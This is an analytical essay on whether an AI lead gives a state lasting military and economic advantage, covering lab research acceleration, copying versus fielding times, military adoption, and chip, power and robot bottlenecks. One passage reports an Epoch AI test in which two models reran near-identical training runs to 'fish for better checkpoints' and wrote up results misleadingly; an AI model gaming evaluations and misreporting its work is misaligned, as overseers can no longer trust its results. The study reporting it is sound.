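Measurements from 2026 show AI doing a large and fast-growing share of the work at leading companies, but they show much less clearly how much this has sped up progress.

OpenAI's November report covers the inputs, methods and outputs of research. It estimates agents' success rates from work that OpenAI's researchers delegated to them. These rates are more realistic than benchmark scores but harder to interpret, because people tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage. The estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. That doubling understates the agents' improvement if researchers began delegating more ambitious tasks, and overstates it if they learned to avoid the agents' weak spots.

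OpenAI's use of agents grew even faster. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to Zach Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI, and agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In the November report the median was $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that growth had recently sped up to the rate in its title. But these figures measure input, so agents' failed attempts count as much as their successful ones.

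Outside evaluators have tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from the extra chips.

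The dispute matters for followers because acceleration from AI alone would go to whoever has the best models. If acceleration also requires a matching increase in research compute, a state with good models but few chips would get much less of it.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a research project from start to finish. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, to invent a new way of improving a trained model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen this technique.

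Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjustment for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models also wrote up their results misleadingly.

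Misleading reports seriously hinder self-improvement because people have to check every result, which makes checking the slowest step. If nobody checked, the errors could carry over into the next model.

The human technique was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still failed to match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out a known idea. However, Owen and Bye compared the models with only one human invention, which may have been unusually good.

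### When faster research helps only the leader

AI could transform research without helping any one country pull ahead. If AI speeds up everyone's research equally, discoveries come faster but the follower stays the same distance behind on the path. Such a speedup widens the capability gap while progress is accelerating, as in the earlier calculations. The lead time itself grows only if the leader's research speeds up more than the follower's.

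Companies sell access to many of their best models, so a follower's engineers can use the same coding agent as the leader's engineers unless the developer blocks them. The leader's private advantage is then limited to its unreleased models, the time it has had to organise work around them, and the number of copies it can afford to run. Mink lists early access and large budgets for running models among the possible advantages of leading laboratories, but notes that the size of these advantages is hard to measure.

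A small experiment suggests how much a better model might speed up research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task whose results are easy to measure, and other research might gain less.

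If the leader always had a model that much better, and the gain applied to all of its research labour, it would progress about 1.4 times as fast as a follower with the same chips, according to Greenblatt's formula. But a follower has less to discover, because it can see which approaches worked. If copying an advance took 60 per cent of the effort of discovering it, the follower would make the same advances 1.7 times as fast for a given effort, and the lead would shrink. The lead would grow only if copying took more than about 72 per cent of the effort. Technological feedback and diffusion have similarly opposing effects in Sytsma's economic model.

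The leader can make copying harder by keeping its methods secret. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently thinks competitors would benefit from knowing how it uses AI in research. Copying can also be difficult when the method is known. In Epoch AI's test, models that knew the human technique still could not fully reproduce it. A follower with a leaked paper may still need skilled people to make the idea work, though better models will need less help.

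Secrecy also makes it hard for a follower to judge how far behind it is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. A sharp rise in the published share of research done by AI would give a rival some warning that a self-improvement loop was starting, before it saw the resulting models.

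The leader may also choose to slow the loop down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and cross each limit only when they can better understand and monitor their AI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, supports shared measures of this kind in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and argues that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. But the proposed measure misses gains from the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A follower could ignore the limits and catch up while the leader pauses, or appear to respect them while improving its models in ways the measure does not detect.

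## Acting before rivals can copy

A temporary lead can still matter if the leader uses it in time. Whether it can depends on two durations. Fielding time is how long the leader takes to turn a new capability into equipment in service, with people trained to use it. Copying time is how long the follower takes to match the capability. The difference between them is how long the leader can use its lead before the follower matches it:

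time left to use the lead = copying time − fielding time

Suppose a follower needs nine months to copy a capability and the leader needs three years to field it. The follower matches the capability more than two years before the leader can use it. If AI makes fielding ten times faster, the leader needs only 3.6 months and has about five months to act before the follower catches up. But if AI also makes copying ten times faster, the follower needs only 27 days and again catches up before the leader can act. In this example, the leader gets time to act only if AI speeds up fielding more than four times as much as copying.

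The formula understates the leader's advantage, because the follower also needs time to field what it copies. The times in the table are in months from the leader's discovery and assume that both sides field equally fast.

| Case | Leader has it in service | Follower has copied it | Follower has it in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying takes 9 months, fielding 36 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Fielding is ten times faster | 3.6 | 9 | 12.6 |
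| Fielding and copying are both ten times faster | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The leader alone has the new equipment in service for nine months in the first two cases and for 27 days in the third. Faster fielding doesn't lengthen this period if the follower fields faster too, but it does let the leader surprise the follower. In the first case, the follower has over two years to study the capability and prepare countermeasures before it faces the leader's weapons, whereas in the second it faces those weapons five months before it can copy them.

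A follower may also field new equipment faster than the leader. If it started nine months behind but took two years where the leader took three, it would have the equipment in service after 33 months, three months before the country that invented it.

The American atomic monopoly resembled the first case. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the bomb, while the United States took about six to build the 400 warheads its planners wanted.

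### How much progress fits into a short lead

The value of a nine-month lead depends on how much technology changes in nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) uses this point in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to argue that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, even if the sceptics are right about how AI will progress. In their picture, many projects advance gradually and learn from one another, as in the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

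Kokotajlo's evidence is how quickly industrial-era weapons became obsolete. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 outdated by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. A country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could therefore have conquered it. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years' worth would take between about four months and three years, and technology companies often lead their rivals by that long. He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

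Britain tried to keep its inventions at home during the Industrial Revolution, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, and no country got 30 years ahead. Kokotajlo expected an AI project to keep its secrets better, because a single company can guard information more easily than a whole economy can. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because leaks and spying would still depend on people in ordinary institutions. If he is right, AI would shorten fielding time more than copying time, as the speed argument requires. But this applies only to theft, and a follower that used its own AI to rediscover the leader's methods would also copy faster.

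Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the argument. He had treated a lead in time as equivalent to a lead in unpublished ideas. If the leader has a year's worth of ideas that nobody else knows, and everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower can rediscover those ideas in about five weeks. The leader stays a year ahead only if its stock of unpublished ideas also grows tenfold.

He explains the difference with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But if most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance hardly grows and the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind. Published research is like the wind because it speeds up everyone.

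The correction greatly affects the size of the lead. A leader that relies mostly on shared research stays about one year of old-fashioned progress ahead, and a lead of that size rarely decided a war in the industrial era. To turn a one-year lead into the equivalent of ten, the leader has to make most of the additional progress itself and keep it secret. Kokotajlo still thought a company producing about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research could gain a decisive advantage. He also suggested a government could hide its discoveries for longer than a company, because it can pay for research through taxes and doesn't need to sell the results.

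Using a discovery can reveal it to rivals. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. A leader could delay copying by keeping a capability secret while deploying it. If rivals needed nine months to copy the capability, six months of complete secrecy would mean they caught up after 15 months. But equipping an army in secret is much harder than hiding a model in a data centre, so secrecy works best for capabilities that need little new equipment.

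The same two authors accept that leads in things that are hard to manufacture can last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If AI-designed weapons were equally hard to make, the leader would take longer to field them, but a follower with an equally good AI would still lack them. Slow manufacturing can therefore prolong a lead once the leader has built the weapons.

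### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for the value of a technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors, tank sights and early stealth, none of which was miraculous. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

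At the pace Aschenbrenner describes, only the longer leads would be worth decades of military progress. A century of progress in less than a decade is slightly more than ten times the old pace. At ten times the old pace, a three-year lead is worth 30 years of progress, a one-year lead ten years, and a six-month lead five. For six months to be worth 20 years, military technology would have to advance at 40 times the old pace.

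Iraq was also a much easier opponent than a rival great power would be. It had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could attack without risking its own cities. The coalition's forces were better trained and organised too, and casualty figures can't separate the effects of training from those of technology. Weisiger similarly expects AGI to help less against an advanced military. He thinks the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 showed that armies unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite opponent conventionally.

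The comparison also leaves out the time needed to field new weapons, because the coalition already had its superior weapons in service when Iraq invaded Kuwait. It still spent over five months moving forces to the region and more than five weeks bombing Iraqi targets before the ground war began. The campaign took nearly seven months from the first deployments to the ceasefire, which would fit into nine months of superiority but not into 27 days. The coalition also used its enormous lead to free Kuwait, not to take over Iraq, and left Saddam Hussein's government in power.

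### Organisations as a brake

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that a few months' lead in AGI would be critical. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in arguing that great-power competition depends less on who invents a technology than on who puts it to use. Firms need time to develop products, train workers and reorganise themselves, and in their view better AI would do little to shorten this process. The essay put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in AI models. It put China much further behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, which would be the American advantages that matter.

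Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (the decision to use those products), which move at different speeds. An intelligence explosion would speed up invention first. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* maintains that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and would still do so even if AI could improve itself.

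Many of the national security officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, including Danzig, regarded adoption as the decisive factor. For comparison, Pruet and colleagues point out that factories at first used electricity as a direct substitute for centralised mechanical power, without changing much else. They add that even if cryptographers had quickly developed codes that quantum computers can't break, organisations would have needed many years to switch to them.

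Pruet and colleagues also propose a measure of one part of fielding time. Their "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and when that computing is available. In a crisis, a country with many scattered data centres could do worse on this measure than a rival with fewer chips but closer links between its computing and its armed forces.

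*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that this view looks at the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users set the pace and people have mostly adopted AI without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals had been slow to install official prediction tools. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. An AI model can fit into existing work much as a junior colleague does, so it requires less training and reorganisation than earlier technologies did.

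Part of the disagreement is about how to measure AI use. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but Narayanan stresses that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Neither figure is quite the right measure for a military lead, because a general could get a war-winning idea from AI in a single session, but thousands of people would still have to carry it out.

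The AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid change requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. The companies can do this most easily because they know their own models well and face little regulation. A superintelligence might then help to remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. This argument is convincing for work that a few people and many AI agents can do alone, such as research or hacking. It is less convincing for a new kind of air force, which needs pilots, mechanics, spare parts and commanders who have practised working together. Armed forces can also prevent the kind of informal adoption in which a doctor opens ChatGPT on a phone, since officers aren't allowed to put secret war plans into it.

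### How quickly armed forces have adopted AI

Military adoption in 2026 was fast by the standards of earlier technologies. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure, so officials may be counting users in different ways. On either count, more than half of the workforce tried the system within ten months.

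Staff had also built 100,000 AI agents on the platform by April. But these figures measure access and activity, not military power. The platform began mainly as a tool for office work, so it resembles the factories that switched power sources but kept the same layout. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was only now looking at how to change its approach to agents and the work they do.

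Access to sensitive work has come more slowly. The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025, but it added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil only at the end of August 2026. That wait of more than a year was over three times as long as DeepSeek took to match o1. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing and covered only unclassified work. In September, officials were still planning to extend the platform's frontier models to secret and top-secret networks.

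Military operations did, however, involve AI. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Sullivan (2026) argues that armed forces adopt AI faster than civilian organisations because they fear falling behind an enemy, work in secret, and leave taxpayers and civilians to bear many of the consequences of failure. He notes that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves treat military AI as an exception that needs separate analysis. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because of the company's limits on military use of its models. Less than 24 hours later, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the start of operations in Iran, which suggests that AI was already part of how they worked.

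Sullivan's most striking example of speed is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. With AI tools, Israel's military went from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day, more than 700 times the earlier rate. Some of the increase probably came from the war itself, and outsiders can't tell how accurate the tools were. But the case suggests that AI can quickly remove a bottleneck in analysis when the aircraft and bombs are already available.

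War also shortens testing. Ukraine's Brave1 programme lets foreign companies try weapons at the front, where they get feedback almost at once without waiting months for permits. A follower at war could therefore field new technology faster than a leader at peace. The Pentagon's AI strategy tries to create similar urgency in peacetime. It declares that "speed wins", threatens the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, and tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. A leader that skips tests to save time may find out during an attack that its systems don't work.

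Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons whom Rodriguez interviewed, calls the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition" between organisational cultures. He thinks "arms race" is the wrong description because AI makes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. If he is right, a country that is months behind in developing AI could be level or ahead in using it.

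### Quick action and lasting effects

The leader still needs time to use a capability after fielding it. Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could secure a lasting win in an AI race only by permanently disabling its rival. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it to prevent a recovery, or threaten it so credibly that it submitted for good. A leader that only wins a battle during its months of superiority will face a better-equipped rival afterwards.

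Cyberattack is the quickest option. Scharre expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest because it does not depend on physical logistics. In a passage of *AI 2027* quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be decisive before anyone deploys them widely, because they could hack and shut down the militaries of countries that lack superintelligence. Cyberattack brings the formula's fielding time close to zero, so even 27 days could be useful.

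But damage to software is often easier to repair than damage to factories or armies. If an attack shut down the follower's AI research for a month, a nine-month copying time would become ten months. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to keep finding new ways into the follower's systems, even after the follower had rebuilt them and disconnected the most important ones, or follow the cyberattack with physical force, which tends to have more lasting effects but takes longer to prepare.

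The leader also has to choose when to act without knowing how long copying will take. In the summer of 1949, the CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in mid-1953, so an American plan to exploit the atomic monopoly in 1952 would have seemed to leave a year to spare. But the monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

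## Physical bottlenecks: chips, power, factories and experiments

An AGI might design a weapon, a medicine or a power station within hours, but somebody would still have to supply the materials, machines, energy and tests. A shortage of any one of these holds up everything else. The supply of AI is a good example. If each new AI chip needs a processor, a set of memory, a place on a packaging line and a site with electricity, then:

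new AI chips in use = smallest of (processors, memory sets, packaging places, powered sites)

Suppose a country can make a million processors a year but has enough memory for only 600,000, packaging for 800,000 and power for 700,000. It can use only 600,000 of them. Another processor factory would not raise that number, and doubling the memory supply would raise it only to 700,000, because power would then be the limit.

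AI can help by finding substitutes, such as a chip design that needs less memory. But the new design also needs a production line, so a leader only months ahead has to work mostly with existing factories and power stations.

### Chips and memory

Factories for advanced chips are among the slowest to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced processors, broke ground on its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. At that pace, a leader that ordered a plant on the day it developed AGI would wait more than three years for the first chips.

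A finished processor can't be used for AI without high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed it data very quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The International Energy Agency (IEA) lists both memory and packaging among the obstacles to new data centres in its slides for *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). In the full report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) expect the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

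Money has not solved the problem. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Spencer and Singh expected this spending to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. But suppliers worry about building too much capacity. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the report, reports a wait of one to two years for high-end memory and forecasts modest expansion of existing factories and few new ones.

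### Electricity and grid connections

In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the projection implies growth of about 16 per cent a year. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full capacity all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, equal to most of the projected increase.

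Morales identifies power grids, not AI chips, as the real bottleneck. Developers can put up the buildings quickly. In 2024 xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. But the wait for new transformers is two to three years, and for new gas turbines it is five, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. Of the 70 gigawatts of on-site power that developers proposed for data centres, only 5.6 gigawatts was under construction. Spencer and Singh explain that these plants also have to be 30 to 70 per cent larger than the demand they serve, because an isolated site needs spare capacity.

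Rules cause part of the delay. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, were waiting for grid connections worldwide. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect in the near term. A government that considered AI a matter of national survival could also move its data centres to the front of the queue, but it would have a harder time getting turbines that had not yet been built.

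A data centre with a fixed power supply can do far more of the same AI work each year, because the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. However, Spencer and Singh also find that newer uses, such as agents and video generation, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. The power shortage therefore limits how many demanding tasks a leader can run at once more than it limits the quality of its best model.

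### Experiments

Faster thinking helps least in fields where researchers have to wait for experimental results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics, computer science and computational biology, which can advance through reasoning or simulation, will progress faster than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little time faster design can save. The company settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, on 18 December, even though they treated it as an emergency and the company prepared for mass production before it had the trial results. The last and largest trial enrolled about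 30,000 volunteers, and researchers had to wait until enough of them had caught the virus to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

Better AI could save more time by predicting which drugs will fail, since roughly nine in ten that enter human trials never reach the market. A government could also waive some approvals or allow researchers to deliberately infect volunteers. But a trial would still have to run for a year to observe a side effect that takes that long to develop.

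When experiments are slow, the follower usually benefits, because it can skip the leader's failures if it learns which design passed the tests. Weapons tests in the open air or at sea are also hard to hide from satellites.

### Export controls and Chinese chips

Bottlenecks can also protect a leader that controls the scarce input. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, although it has changed the rules several times. In December 2024 it extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. The Netherlands has never let the Dutch company ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China.

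A few years after the export controls began, the United States still had a large lead in compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch could identify, and China about 15 per cent. This five-to-one ratio is rough, because the estimate covered only a minority of the world's AI chips and Chinese owners had good reason to keep their clusters secret.

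By 2026 Chinese companies were designing new chips faster than they could make them. In September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, by nine months. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the company also admitted supply could not keep up with demand. Chairman Xu Zhijun said Huawei could not meet demand even within China and had no capacity to expand abroad in the short term, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (SETN, 2026). An earlier Straits Times report, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), said Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, and that its chips still trailed Nvidia's best.

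Huawei also cut its planned Ascend 960 cluster from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts cited by SETN attribute this to limited production and a memory shortage. A smaller cluster does not necessarily mean fewer chips in total, since customers can link several together. But in December Huawei asked prospective buyers of the training chip to supply their own high-bandwidth memory, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*. This is strong evidence that memory was limiting production.

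At a conference in February 2027, Huawei's researchers plan to present a memory design with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the latest standard. But manufacturing a design in large numbers is much harder than presenting it, and memory makers need years of practice to stack chips with few defects.

Smuggling makes the controls less effective. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. For comparison, an American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Smuggled chips may therefore have been an important part of China's supply, but at the low end of the range they may have made little difference. Chinese companies have also legally rented chips in data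 centres abroad.

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI servers as Nvidia retreated. Guaranteed customers make it safer to invest in new factories, so controls that preserve a lead for five years may help end it in ten. Losing the lead later may not matter to a leader that expects to do something irreversible within those five years.

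A follower can also get more from its chips by concentrating them. Suppose the leader has five times as much compute but divides it among many companies, so that its largest project gets a tenth. The follower could match that project by giving half of its own compute to a single developer. It would still have far less compute than the leader for running the finished model, so it might equal the leader's best AI but have many fewer copies working in laboratories and armed forces.

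Cheap, abundant electricity also helps, because it can make up for inefficient chips, though not for a shortage of them. A chip that does half as much work per watt needs twice the power to do the same job, and China has been adding power quickly. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) puts growth in electricity demand that year at 5.5 per cent in China and close to 2 per cent in the United States. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so its growth in demand is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

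Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months and lists export controls among several causes. Even a large chip shortage may therefore cause only a fairly short lag in models.

### Robots that build robots

Some analysts expect AGI to remove most industrial bottlenecks by automating physical work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages: AI directing human workers, then fully automated physical labour, and finally nanotechnology. By the last stage, the amount of physical labour could double in days.

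*The industrial explosion* estimates that in the first stage, which needs no robots, AI could make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as well run, and that the number of manual workers might double. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate is least plausible where something other than labour is scarce. For example, a transformer plant with ten times the effective workforce will not make ten times as many transformers if it can't get enough steel.

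There is a good argument that the loop could keep going once robots do the work. Although discoveries get harder to find, a second identical factory makes as much as the first as long as materials and energy last. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, covers the case for weekly doubling times and the limits set by natural resources.

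How much this would help a leader depends on the doubling time. Over a nine-month lead, robot production would grow 1.7-fold if it doubled every year, 8-fold if it doubled every three months, and 512-fold if it doubled every month. At the slowest rate, the leader would gain little before the follower could start the same process.

Current growth is closest to the slow case. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated production in 2025 and the trend since 2022:

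| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoid robots is the least reliable, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière also looked at how fast production grew after demand surged. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after mobilisation. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock would cut the doubling time for drones, robot arms and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months.

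Precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are the parts most likely to run short. A basic humanoid needs six of one kind and four of another, and the world made about three million of the first and two million of the second in 2026. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 times that production of both kinds, even if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase in production plausible by 2030 if demand surges.

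They conclude that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so these robots would still be a small addition to the workforce, even if each worked around the clock. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year. A billion a year would be hard to achieve in that time, so building the billions of drones Aschenbrenner describes would probably require a lead of more than three years.

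AGI could exceed these forecasts, which assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots do not yet build robots. But the Forethought version of the essay expects industry to accelerate later and more slowly than software. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but building millions of robots would take years. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, compared with perhaps every one to four years for robot technology.

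Long construction times for mines and factories would delay very fast growth, but they wouldn't prevent it once the first ones opened, though people often cite them as a reason the economy couldn't double every year. If a mine takes three years to open and demand doubles every year, a planner can start enough mines now to supply eight times as much ore in three years. But the delay matters a great deal to a leader that is nine months ahead, because its first new mine would open more than two years after the follower had caught up.

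### Chinese factories and American models

China could lose the race to AGI and still be first to use it on a large scale. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Suppose an American AGI designs a valuable military robot, and China needs nine months to develop an AI that can do the same. If the factory then takes eight months to build in China and 24 in the US, the Chinese factory opens in month 17, seven months before the American one. With these construction times, China would be first as long as its AI was less than 16 months behind.

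The United States could avoid this by converting existing factories. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a Louisville plant to make electric vehicles. At the faster end of that range, American production would start in month eight, nine months before China's. Existing car plants could therefore do more to preserve a short American lead than any factory the country started building after developing AGI.

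China's advantage also comes from having suppliers, assemblers and customers close together, which lets them improve a product quickly. Chinese companies sell basic four-legged robots for about $1,600, over 90 per cent less than their American rival Boston Dynamics charges. They are expanding the production of reducers in the same way. The same approach works less well for chips, partly because chips need to be accurate to nanometres, a thousand times finer than the micrometres needed for reducers.

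A large industrial base matters most if both sides have similar AI. China produces nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods and the United States about 17 per cent. If AI multiplied both countries' output equally, China would keep its advantage. If it raised American output tenfold before China benefited at all, the United States would produce almost six times as much as China. But such an increase could hardly happen within a few months, because it would require far more materials, machines and power. Slow industrial growth gives China time to obtain similar AI before the United States overtakes its output.

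Robots also need chips to run the AI that controls them. A follower with millions of robots but too little compute might have to give them simpler software, which would be good enough for welding or carrying boxes but perhaps not for fighting.

### When scarcity preserves a lead

How a shortage affects relative power depends on which side it slows more. Suppose the leader starts with five times the follower's compute, and each side's compute would double every year without a shortage but grow by only 50% a year with one.

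| Side that the shortage slows | Leader's advantage after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Follower only | 8.9-fold | 15.8-fold |
| Leader only | 2.8-fold | 1.6-fold |

Even a shortage that affects both sides equally can make a lead less useful. A leader with five times the follower's compute keeps that advantage but needs longer to turn its AI into weapons and factories, while the follower can still copy the leader's software. Scarcity preserves a lead only if the leader already has enough of the scarce input and the follower cannot make, smuggle or do without it until the leader has finished using its advantage.

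High-bandwidth memory met much of this description in 2026, at least for the next few years. The United States is more vulnerable in electrical equipment. Spencer and Singh warn that some data centre technologies, including power electronics and transformers, depend on critical inputs from a small number of producers, notably China. If the United States cut off China's memory supply and China cut off those inputs, each would be short of something that takes years to replace. The United States could still run the data centres it had already built, so its existing compute would matter more than its plans for new sites.

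## Espionage, distillation and the measured lag of followers

A shortage of memory chips delays a follower's data centres, but it can't stop research findings and model files from crossing borders. AI capability spreads through published research, staff who change employers, theft of research secrets or model weights, independent discovery, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). These routes differ widely in how much they give the follower and how hard they are for the leader to close.

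### Papers, staff and stolen secrets

Published research gives every country the same ideas at about the same time. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Leading American companies now publish much less about how they train their best models. Papers also tend to leave out failed experiments.

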